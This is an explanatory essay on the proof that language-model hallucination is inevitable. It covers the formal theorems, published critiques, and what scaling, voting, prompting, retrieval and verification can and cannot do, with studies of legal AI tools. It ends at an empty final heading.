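# What Ziwei Xu's proof that hallucination is inevitable implies for reducing errors and deploying language models safely

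## The theorem behind the argument

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Sometimes the text is fluent but false. For example, a model may cite a court case that never happened, or give a wrong sum in the same tone as a right one. Researchers call this hallucination, and most of their work on it has been inventing remedies and measuring how well they work. Measurement cannot settle whether hallucination can be eliminated completely, because nobody can test a model on every possible input. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a mathematical proof to show that it cannot be. They proved that for every language model a computer can run, there is some task a computer could perform on which the model gives wrong answers, no matter how many examples it has learned from.

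Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli wrote the paper at the National University of Singapore's School of Computing. Xu has since joined FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. According to its page *Ziwei Xu*, he works on the safety of AI agents and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

### The formal world

Nobody has a precise general definition of truth for ordinary language, so *Hallucination is Inevitable* defines hallucination in a simpler setting. It numbers all finite strings of text as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A *ground truth function*, f, gives the single correct output for every string. For the input "Is shark a fish or mammal?" the output might be "Fish." The *formal world* of f is the set of all pairs of an input and its correct output.

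Xu et al. assume that f is a total computable function, which means that some program calculates it and finishes on every input. This assumption makes their result harder to prove, because a language model is itself a program and must fail on any f that no program can calculate. Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that, for yes-or-no questions, that failure is just the undecidability that Church and Turing established in the 1930s.

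The model, h, is also a total computable function from strings to strings. The proof assumes nothing else about it, such as its architecture or size. Training starts with an untrained model, updates it on the pair (s₀, f(s₀)), then updates it again on (s₁, f(s₁)), and so on. Training may use any number of pairs, run for any length of time and stop by any rule, as long as it does stop. The model's final state is the one people use. The model gets information about f only through input-output pairs. It is not given the program for f or a database to consult while it answers.

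A model *hallucinates* on f if it gets at least one input wrong in every training state, meaning before training and after each training pair. This definition is strict, since one wrong string among infinitely many is enough for a state to fail, and a misplaced comma counts as much as an invented court case. But a model that makes thousands of mistakes early in training and then reaches a state with no errors does not hallucinate. Xu and coauthors acknowledge that hallucination in this sense is "no longer related to correctness or factualness in the real world".

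### The diagonal proof

The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the essentials appear in a small case with three models and three questions, where every answer is a whole number.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| f | 5 | 3 | 4 |

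We build f by adding one to each number on the diagonal. Model 0 answers 4 to s₀, so the correct answer to s₀ is 5. Model 1 answers 2 to s₁, so the correct answer there is 3, and by the same rule the correct answer to s₂ is 4. Each model is therefore wrong at least once. Model 2 is right about s₀ but wrong about s₂.

In the full proof, the table has infinitely many rows and columns, and each row is one model at one stage of its training. Model i after j training pairs goes in row k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, so Model 2 after one pair is in row 7. More training moves a model to a different row, but f differs from every row on at least one input. The models learn from f itself, but the construction isn't circular, because the model in row k has seen at most the first k pairs, and f is fixed on those inputs before f(s_k) is defined. The function is also computable, because f(s_k) can be found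 by running the program for row k on s_k and replacing its answer with a different string.

The construction needs a program that can list the models, but no program can list all total computable functions and nothing else. If a program could list them as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, the function g(i) = hᵢ(i) + 1 would be total and computable, yet missing from the list. The proof therefore proceeds in three steps.

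- **Theorem 1** covers all models that a given checking program can prove to be total computable. There is one computable f on which every one of them hallucinates.
- **Theorem 2** covers any set of models that a program can list. There is one computable f on which every state of every model in the set is wrong for infinitely many inputs.
- **Theorem 3** covers each computable model taken singly. For every such model there is a computable f on which each of its states is wrong for infinitely many inputs.

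The proof of Theorem 2 makes f differ from more of the table. The correct answer to s₁ must now avoid the answers of both Model 0 and Model 1, which are 7 and 2, and the correct answer to s₂ must avoid 1, 9 and 3. The state in row k is then wrong on s_k and on every later string. These infinitely many errors can still be very rare in practice, because if the numbering puts short strings first, the finite stretch before s_k may contain everything that people ever type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good data can push the probability of such errors as close to zero as one likes.

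Theorem 3 follows from applying Theorem 2 to a set containing only one model. It shows that each model fails on some function, which may differ from model to model, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. No computable function f makes every computable model fail, because a program that computes f is itself a model that makes no errors on f. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove the more useful result that, for any class of total computable functions that a program can list, some model can learn every function in the class, each from a finite training set. Theorem 3 is therefore compatible with a perfect model for a particular job.

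An example in another appendix shows how closely the function depends on the model. The task is to learn an ordering of strings, much like a ranking of films. The model is trained on how the first 2n strings compare, and is then asked whether s₂ₙ₊₁ comes before s₂ₙ. If it answers yes, Xu and colleagues place s₂ₙ₊₁ after s₂ₙ, and if it answers no, they place it before. Repeating this for every n gives a complete, computable ordering in which the model is wrong about each new pair, though a different model might get those pairs right.

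Suzuki and colleagues prove a version with the quantifiers reversed, in which a single ground truth makes all models fail on infinitely many inputs. To do so, they drop the requirement that the ground truth be computable. A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because the argument does not establish how often errors occur. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) is more accurate in saying that no computable model can learn all ground truth functions.

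As a corollary of Theorem 3, Xu and colleagues state that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model and its routine for checking and correcting its own answers together form one computable function, so the theorem still applies. The corollary rules out self-correction that works for every computable f, but still allows a model to remove all its errors on some particular f.

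*Hallucination is Inevitable* then extends the result to actual language models, on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real one. This step is an addition to the theorem. It holds in a narrow sense, because actual models are computable functions and so each fails on some ground-truth function f. But the diagonal construction gives no reason to expect that f resembles anything a user would ask.

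### Hard problems and running time

*Hallucination is Inevitable* also contains a narrower argument that does apply to recognisable tasks. It assumes that all existing language models run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length. If calculating f takes longer than that, no such model can get f right on every input. The paper lists four problems of this kind.

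| Problem | Correct output | Time needed as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all strings | Every string of length m made from two characters | Exponential, about 2^m steps |
| Presburger arithmetic | "Yes" if a statement of length m about whole numbers, using addition and order but not multiplication, is provable; otherwise "no" | Doubly exponential |
| Subset sum | "Yes" if some of m given integers add up to a given number; otherwise "no" | More than polynomial, if P ≠ NP |
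| Satisfiability | "Yes" if some choice of true and false for m variables makes a logical formula true; otherwise "no" | More than polynomial, if P ≠ NP |

Listing strings is the easiest case to see. There are 128 strings of length 7 and 1,048,576 of length 20, so writing out the answer eventually takes longer than any polynomial time limit allows. Subset sum and satisfiability have short answers, and their difficulty rests on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that a computer cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions it can quickly check.

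Unlike Theorem 3, this argument identifies a single function on which every polynomial-time model fails. Nobody constructed subset sum to make a particular language model fail. But the conclusion depends on the time limit, so it does not apply to a system that may run for as long as the problem requires. All four functions are computable, and Imamura notes that Presburger arithmetic is a standard example of a theory for which an algorithm can in principle answer every question correctly. The argument also concerns the worst case as m grows without bound, so it does not establish a length at which errors begin, and a model could be right on every instance that anyone needs solved.

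The formal definition of "hallucination" is also broader than the ordinary one. A model that lists half a million correct strings and then stops has hallucinated under this definition, though it has made nothing up.

### Bowen Xu's objections to the definitions

Bowen Xu, a Temple University researcher who shares only a surname with Ziwei Xu, accepts in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) that the theorems are valid within their own framework, but he finds the definitions too restrictive. He also thinks hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason: a learner with finite experience has to generalise, and nothing guarantees that the future will fit what it has learned.

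One of his complaints is that the proofs need infinitely many inputs, while the inputs and outputs of real models have limited length. With a finite set of inputs, he argues, enough data and resources could in theory avoid every error. Taken literally, this is correct, because a program can look up answers in a finite table, and neither the diagonal proof nor the running-time argument rules out such a program. But the table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long has nearly 4,700 digits.

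A better learning method can't avoid the problem either, unless it can assume something about the structure of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues show this with a "no free lunch" theorem, a standard type of result in learning theory that also holds for finite sets. If the training examples number at most half of all possible questions, then for any learning method there is a computable ground truth and a selection of questions on which the trained model errs at least a quarter of the time on average, even if the only answers are yes and no.

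Limited memory is a further obstacle. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied models that must tell facts from non-facts when the facts follow no pattern. They found that even with perfect data and optimal training, the best use of limited memory involves assigning high confidence to some non-facts. So the finite-length objection removes the absolute impossibility, but avoiding hallucination by memorising alone would still take more data and storage than any developer could provide.

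Bowen Xu also objects that many questions have several right answers, since one meaning can be expressed in many sentences. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the theorem still holds when several answers count as correct. Suzuki and colleagues give every input a set of acceptable outputs and still obtain infinitely many errors, although each set has only one member in the world they construct for the proof. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) goes further. On the question chosen for each model, it counts every possible answer as correct except the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The guaranteed probability of a wrong answer is small, however. With a thousand possible answers, it is at least one in a thousand. The theorem no longer holds if "I don't know" is always acceptable, because a model could then avoid every error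 by never answering. The limit then applies to how many questions the model can answer, as Imamura shows.

Bowen Xu's remaining objection is to the name. He argues that not every error in a world built to produce errors should be called hallucination. He imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester says 4. This is an inaccurate picture of the theorem because f never changes, so each input has the same correct output before and after training. The ordering example comes closest to his tester, but even there the model's program determines the whole ordering in advance.

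His underlying point stands, however. He would reserve "hallucination" for false memories of the training data and false generalisations from it, and failing on a diagonal function need not involve either. A model can fail on such a function and still never invent a citation. The proof still holds, but his point weakens the inference from it to the errors that worry users. The running-time argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because the correct answers to subset sum are the same for every model. Bowen Xu replies that humans cannot solve such problems either, and that a model can respond that it cannot.

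## Larger models, ensembles and prompting

Developers usually try to reduce hallucination by training a larger model on more data, letting several models vote, or prompting a model to reason in steps and check its own work. Xu and colleagues apply both the diagonal proof and the running-time limit to these methods, and conclude that each can reduce hallucination, and may remove it for some tasks, but cannot remove it for every task.

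### What the proof rules out

A larger model can represent more complicated functions, and more examples help training rule out wrong functions. Xu and colleagues accept that larger models and more data may even eliminate errors on functions that take polynomial time to compute. But a polynomial-time model with more layers still runs in polynomial time, so it can't compute a function that takes exponential time.

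Suppose a model can take m³ steps on an input of length m, and the task needs 2^m steps. From m = 10 onward, the task needs more steps than the model can take. Giving the model a thousand times as many steps raises that threshold to m = 24, which is a real improvement, but no fixed multiple removes the limit. More training data doesn't remove it either, because examples don't give the model more steps to work out a new answer.

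An ensemble puts the same question to several models and takes the majority answer, or lets the models discuss it until they agree. The models and the voting rule together form one computable function, so Theorem 3 applies to an ensemble as it does to a single model. Voting can still greatly reduce errors. If three models each err on 1% of questions, and their errors are independent, two or more of them are wrong on only about 0.03% of questions. Voting doesn't help if the models all make the same mistakes.

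Xu and colleagues illustrate prompting with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A simple recursive program finds F(n) by calculating F(n−1) and F(n−2) separately, which repeats the same work many times. Dynamic programming stores each result and reuses it.

| n | F(n) | Function calls with recursion | Additions with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
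| 5 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 55 | 177 | 9 |
| 20 | 6,765 | 21,891 | 19 |
| 30 | 832,040 | 2,692,537 | 29 |

A prompt that tells the model to work upwards from the smallest terms can therefore replace an infeasibly long calculation with a short one that gives the same answer. This works only when a short method exists, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for subset sum.

The example also shows that the asymptotic categories are a poor guide to ordinary use. The polynomial limit depends on the length of the input, and the seven-character input "1000000" requires a Fibonacci number with 208,988 digits. Even with dynamic programming, the work grows exponentially with the number of digits in n, so no prompt can enable a polynomial-time model to compute every Fibonacci number. A good prompt can still help with all the terms that most people would ask for.

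Xu and colleagues also think it unlikely that prompts can fully describe all ground truth functions. A prompt could describe any one of them, since every computable function has a finite program that someone could paste in. But no model that always finishes can run every such program correctly, for the same reason that no program can list exactly the total computable functions. Whoever writes the prompt must also know the right program, and so supplies the information the model lacks. A prompt that only asks a model to check its own answer adds no information, so the corollary to Theorem 3 still applies.

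### The string-listing experiment

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models on the first of their four hard problems. The models had to list every string of length m made from the letters a and b, and then from a, b and c. The prompt told them to answer directly, not with a script, which ruled out the easy solution of writing a short program. Each model had three runs at each length, with different random seeds, and passed if any run listed all the right strings and no wrong ones. Repeated strings did not count against it.

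| Model | Parameters | Context window (tokens) | First failure on two letters | Strings in that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 4,096 | m = 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 8,000 | m = 4 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175 billion | 16,385 | m = 6 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 8,192 | m = 7 | 128 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Undisclosed | 128,000 | m = 7 | 128 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that neither the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) nor the size of the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) made a significant difference, and that the models were "equally poor". Their results support this for the context window. GPT-4 Turbo's window was almost 16 times as large as GPT-4's, but it failed at the same length, and GPT-3.5 failed sooner than GPT-4 despite having twice its window.

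The results suggest instead that larger models may do better. With a two-letter alphabet, the longest list that Llama 2 completed had 4 strings, while GPT-4 completed one with 64. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the five models come from two companies and also differ in age and training, and the two Llama models have the same number of parameters but different results. Still, the table doesn't suggest that size makes no difference.

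Later studies compared models of different sizes within one family. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the horizon of the Qwen2.5 models rose, with one dip, from 0 at half a billion parameters to 42 at 72 billion, meaning that the largest model correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 42. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar trend when models had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models carried out more steps before going wrong, even when all the models could reason before answering.

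The running-time limit cannot explain the failures in the listing experiment, because it does not give a length at which errors begin. The 128 strings of length 7 contain only 896 characters, and Xu and colleagues were surprised that models failed on answers so much shorter than their context windows.

The same five models also failed at two tasks that need very little computing time. When Xu and colleagues asked for the fifth character of a string, none of the models passed with strings of 256 characters or more, and GPT-4 failed even with 16. In the other task, the models saw examples of binary numbers in order, written with letters instead of digits, and had to judge whether other pairs were in order. All five failed every version. Xu and colleagues suggest that the fifth-character failures came from gaps in the training data, or from models falling short of what they could do in theory.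 This could also explain the listing failures.

These models are now outdated, but their successors have made mistakes on equally simple tasks. When Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only a number, it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It also gave the wrong answer when asked whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols that contained many repeated stretches. All three failed on a substantial share, and on longer strings their accuracy often fell well below 50%. Copying needs only about one step per symbol, so no exponential bound applies. Wen and colleagues trace the failures to the way models encode the position of each token. A model tends to find a similar stretch of text and copy whatever follows it, so it continues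 from the wrong place when stretches repeat.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on copying examples did not fix the problem. But a new position encoding, which arranges text in rows and columns, let small one-layer models copy strings perfectly at up to 1,000 times the length they had trained on. Theorem 3 holds for every design, so it can't explain a failure that a change of design removes.

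### Longer reasoning and repeated votes

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) asked six of these models to write down every distinct ordering of a list of numbers, some of which may repeat. This task is much like string listing. For example, the list 1, 3, 1 has three distinct orderings, 113, 131 and 311. The paper scored each model by its *solution coverage ratio*, the share of correct orderings it found, so a model that found two of these three would score 0.67.

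They ran three open models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, ten times each with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They ran the three strongest models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, only once each, so the results don't show how much those models' scores vary. Coverage eventually fell for all six models as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for the smaller ones. Two of the three people who wrote the 2024 proof had now found the effect of size that the earlier paper dismissed. The token limit may have lowered some scores, since the 5,040 orderings of seven different numbers would not fit within it.

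Lu and colleagues explain the decline with a model of a careless search. Imagine a tree in which reaching a solution takes d two-way choices, and k of the endpoints are solutions. If q is the chance of not missing the necessary branch at a choice, the chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^k.

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, success is almost certain at depth 5, but its probability falls to 77% at depth 20 and 6% at depth 50. A test of short problems could therefore make a careless searcher look perfect. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the solutions as independent, while nearby endpoints share branches. Listing is harder because it requires finding every solution, not just one.

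The models' written reasoning shows where they go wrong. One model, asked to find the largest number in each run of five consecutive numbers, miscounted a list of 30 numbers as 29 and stopped one run too early. Another, counting the letter h in a line of text, skipped a group of letters and later reported letters beyond the end of the line. A third, QwQ-32B, repeated the same loop 90 times in an arithmetic puzzle until it ran out of tokens. Sometimes a model does not attempt the task. In *PEA* (2025), models that covered less than a tenth of the orderings of a set of strings had given instructions for generating them instead. Such an answer is a hallucination in the formal sense, even though the instructions may be good.

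Chain of thought can still help a great deal. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared 90 models with their reasoning switched on and off. The models that gained the most could count 10 to 15 items without reasoning and 70 to 85 with it. The model with the worst result used up its whole token budget on every list of more than 40 items.

Researchers disagree about why models fail at long tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accuracy fell as one would expect from many small random errors, even when the prompt spelled out the method. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. This matters for ensembles because voting cancels random errors but does not help with a step that most voters get wrong.

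Voting can be very effective when the steps are easy enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so its length grows exponentially, as it does in string listing. Each call to a language model handled a single move, and the system collected votes on that move until one answer was ahead by a set margin. It also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. With 20 disks it completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Theorem 3 still applies to the whole system, but the polynomial limit does not if the system can make as many calls as the puzzle requires.

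*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar success on a calculation in which each step depends on earlier ones. A model tracked exact values through the 196 steps of MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a short fingerprint, using repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable. A system that was 99% accurate at each step and could not correct errors would finish such a calculation correctly only about 14% of the time.

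### Infinitely many errors, almost never met

Theorem 3 does not establish how often errors occur, and Suzuki and colleagues base their reply on this. They consider a model's *hallucination probability*, the chance that it errs on an input drawn from a stated distribution, rather than the number of inputs it gets wrong.

Suppose the inputs are numbered from 0, and input i comes up with probability (1/2)^(i+1). Half of all questions are input 0, a quarter are input 1, and so on. A model that is right on inputs 0 to 19 and wrong on all the others fails on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs have a total probability of (1/2)^20, so its error rate is about one in a million. That rate depends on what people ask as well as on the model. If users asked only about inputs from 20 onwards, the same model would always be wrong.

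Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the hallucination probability as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth and the distribution of questions. Their proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in the training data, returns the stored answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise gives an empty reply. This works because there are only finitely many strings below any given length. One can pick a length that few questions exceed and collect enough examples to include nearly every likely question below that length.

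The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues add that the argument essentially still works if the most common answer to each question is acceptable.
- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, one needs a guarantee about how many questions fall below each length. Without that guarantee the error probability still approaches zero, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will take.

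The proof requires more than (2A^(n+1)/ε) × ln(A^(n+1)/ε) examples, where A is the number of characters in the alphabet, n is the cutoff in characters, and ε is the target for both the error probability and the risk of an unlucky training set. For 27 characters, a cutoff of ten and a target of 1%, that is about 4.5 × 10^19 examples, and even this assumes that no more than 0.5% of questions are longer than ten characters. Each character added to the cutoff multiplies the requirement by more than 27.

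Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a cleverer algorithm would not avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. But Suzuki and colleagues use Rote Memorizer only for the proof and do not treat its data requirement as an estimate for actual language models, which can exploit the structure of language.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm, not by the limit that the diagonal argument establishes. This convincingly answers anyone who uses Theorem 3 to explain everyday mistakes. It is a much less useful guide to how low error rates can go, because developers cannot collect as much data as the result requires, and users do not always ask the kinds of questions that appeared in training. They also accept that whether a tiny probability of error is tolerable can depend on the application.

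In an appendix to the revised version of their paper, Xu and colleagues separate their question from questions about error rates. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory, deals with whether a method can reliably bring the error rate below a chosen level in a reasonable time. No method can guarantee this for every computable function and every distribution of inputs if its running time is limited to a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the permitted risk of missing it. Xu and colleagues point out that this does not answer their question, which is whether a model could reach zero errors given unlimited time and data. The PAC result doesn't conflict with the result of Suzuki and colleagues either, because no such polynomial bounds the running time Rote Memorizer needs to achieve low error rates.

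The appendix makes a similar comparison with online learning, in which a learner predicts one answer at a time and its mistakes are counted. One example is the set of all functions that give 0 for every string apart from a finite number of exceptions. There is no upper limit on a learner's mistakes, since a function can have any number of exceptions. But a model that memorises the exceptions and answers 0 to everything else will make no more errors once training has covered them all, so it does not hallucinate in the formal sense. Xu and colleagues leave the size of the risk on real-world problems as an open question, and suggest that probabilistic methods could help bound it.

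## Guardrails, retrieval and outside tools

Developers can also connect a model to outside documents and tools. With *retrieval augmentation*, a program fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Some models can call a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs short programs. A *guardrail* is a programmed limit on what the model may output.

Xu and colleagues judge guardrails, retrieval and outside tools more favourably than larger models or better prompts. A training pair gives the correct output for one input, while a rule or a calculator can give information about the ground truth function f for many inputs at once. They therefore call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to models that use outside knowledge and consider programmed guardrails more powerful than training samples. They expect both to help in the formal world but leave open whether either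 scales to real tasks. In an appendix, they ask whether models can find the right tool for a real problem.

### How far the exemption goes

A model combined with a fixed database and a calculator is still one computable function from questions to answers, as an ensemble is. The proof of Theorem 3 can therefore treat the whole system as the model and construct a new ground-truth function f on which the system makes infinitely many errors. This works even if the calculator is always right, because the construction can keep the true answer to every sum and change only the answers to other questions.

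This objection follows from the definitions in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Imamura makes the closest published argument. It relies only on a system's inputs and outputs, so it applies whether the system is "neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based, or hybrid".

Xu and colleagues' exemption makes sense only if the developer writes the aid with f already in view. If the developer fixes the aid first, the proof can construct an f that the model gets wrong even with the aid. An aid written for a known f may contain a program for f, and a model that runs this program makes no errors. Changing f would then change the aid too, so the diagonal construction has no fixed system to work against.

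The aid's contents also matter. A finite list of questions and correct answers is the same kind of information as a training set, and Theorem 3 already covers models trained on any finite number of such pairs. But a correct procedure for addition gives the answers to infinitely many sums. The exemption therefore fits a calculator better than a table of facts, though a calculator helps only with questions that can be answered by calculation.

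Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer the claim of inevitability with a simple system that uses a database and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates in their sense of stating a plausible falsehood, but it does in the formal sense used in Xu's proof, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer.

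Xu and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues less than it seems. Xu's group accepts that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claims only that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. For example, the system that Kalai's group describes answers 11 to 3 + 8, which is wrong only in a formal world where the sum is defined differently.

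Such a system avoids errors by answering very few questions. Bowen Xu objects that nobody wants a machine that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x but says "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. Imamura proves that for some subjects, no design can avoid this trade-off. One example is arithmetic with addition and multiplication, based on consistent axioms. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute, even if it is allowed to say "I don't know" to all the others.

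A program that searches through all possible proofs one by one would eventually settle every statement that the axioms prove or refute, but it would search forever on a statement that they leave undecided. If it stops at a time limit, it will miss statements whose shortest proofs take longer to find.

### The Oracle Escape Theorem

Shi and colleagues defend retrieval formally by modelling it as an *oracle*, which in computability theory is an outside source that a program can query for answers. According to their Oracle Escape Theorem, there is a ground truth on which every ordinary language model hallucinates but a model with an oracle does not.

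To prove the second half, Shi and colleagues define the ground truth as whatever the oracle answers, and the augmented model as a program that repeats the oracle's answer, so the two always match. "There exists" therefore means that one can choose a ground truth to fit the oracle. The theorem does not establish that every ground truth has a usable oracle, or that any actual collection of documents is such an oracle.

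The first half of the theorem also undermines its application to retrieval. If an ordinary program could produce all the oracle's answers, that program would itself count as a language model under the paper's definitions and would make no errors, which contradicts the first half. The oracle must therefore be uncomputable. A stored database and its search engine are computable, so they cannot be that oracle, and the "absolute escape" that Shi and colleagues claim for retrieval doesn't follow.

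Their own experiment shows a large but imperfect benefit. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on invented scientific facts that it could not have learned beforehand. Over 1,000 questions, retrieval was about 98.6% accurate. With 15% noise in the data, it scored 76.5% on their measure of robustness. A hybrid that also trained the model on frequently requested facts was slightly less accurate, at about 96.5%, but scored 92.3% on robustness with the same noise.

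### Retrieval in legal research

Legal research is a harder test because the relevant documents are numerous and may conflict. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that combine a language model with a legal database. It used a preregistered set of more than 200 questions, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or failed to give proper citations.

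The table combines their results with the average answer lengths in LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Some of the percentages are the published figures subtracted from 100.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
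| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | Over 60% | About 17% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database. These rates include answers that cite a real case for something it does not support, as well as answers that invent a case, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes them as rates of fabricated citations.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool did worse partly because its answers were longer, since a single false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. If every word were equally likely to contain an error, lengthening the Lexis+ answers to 350 words would raise their error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could then explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools.

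Refusing to answer some questions makes a tool's remaining answers more reliable only if it refuses the ones it would have got wrong. Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, yet more than four in ten of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

Search tools usually look for similar wording, but whether a case applies also depends on jurisdiction and date. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. The answer was wrong even though *Casey* is a real case. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, adds that passages may be on topic but lack the necessary fact. When a system searches repeatedly, a false statement from one step can also become the basis for the next search.

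Retrieval can still improve accuracy greatly, from 50.1% to 89.5% in a test reported in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). But the paper notes that standard retrieval cannot distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence that the claim is false. If a search finds no record of a case, the case may not exist, or the database may just lack it.

The legal tools have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, cover different tasks, and describe particular tools at a single point in time. The 17% to 33% range is therefore a poor estimate for current products.

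Errors still occur, however. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes another federal case, from October 2026, in which someone admitted copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Court cases can't provide an error rate because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and leave out the correct answers.

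### Answers that are cheap to check

A tool can be useful without producing the answer, as long as it can check one. In the subset sum problem, how easily a tool can do this depends heavily on what the answer is. Suppose a model is asked whether some of the numbers 13, 22, 37, 45, 58 and 71 add up to 108. If it answers "yes" and gives 13, 37 and 58, a calculator can confirm the answer with one sum.

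If the target is changed to 100, the correct answer is "no", but no subset can serve as evidence. With six numbers, a program can try all 64 subsets. Sixty numbers have about 1.15 × 10^18 subsets, and trying a billion per second would take more than 36 years. A better method splits the numbers into two halves and looks for a total from each half that together add up to the target. This requires only about a billion totals per half, but the work still grows exponentially as numbers are added. Some "no" answers have a short proof. For example, even numbers can never add up to an odd target. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every "no".

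A developer can use this difference to build a simple guardrail. The system accepts a "yes" only if the model supplies a subset that adds up to the target, and it replaces every unproved "no" with "no subset found". It then never gives a false answer, however unreliable the model is, though it may still miss a subset that exists.

Computer-checked mathematics applies the same idea to much harder problems. A program checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in the formal language Lean, and a computer checks them.

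Such a system can make any number of mistakes without a false theorem passing the check, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step. For mathematics, this is a promising sign on the question Xu and colleagues left open about scaling to real tasks. The check works because mathematicians can state precisely what counts as a correct answer, and because a proof contains everything the checker needs.

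A tool that returns correct results does not always provide this protection. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that models with a code interpreter sometimes replaced a mathematical argument with numerical tests. To find a minimum, for instance, a model might try many values and report the smallest result. The interpreter's calculations were right, but testing examples cannot prove a claim about infinitely many values.

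### Answers that are expensive to check

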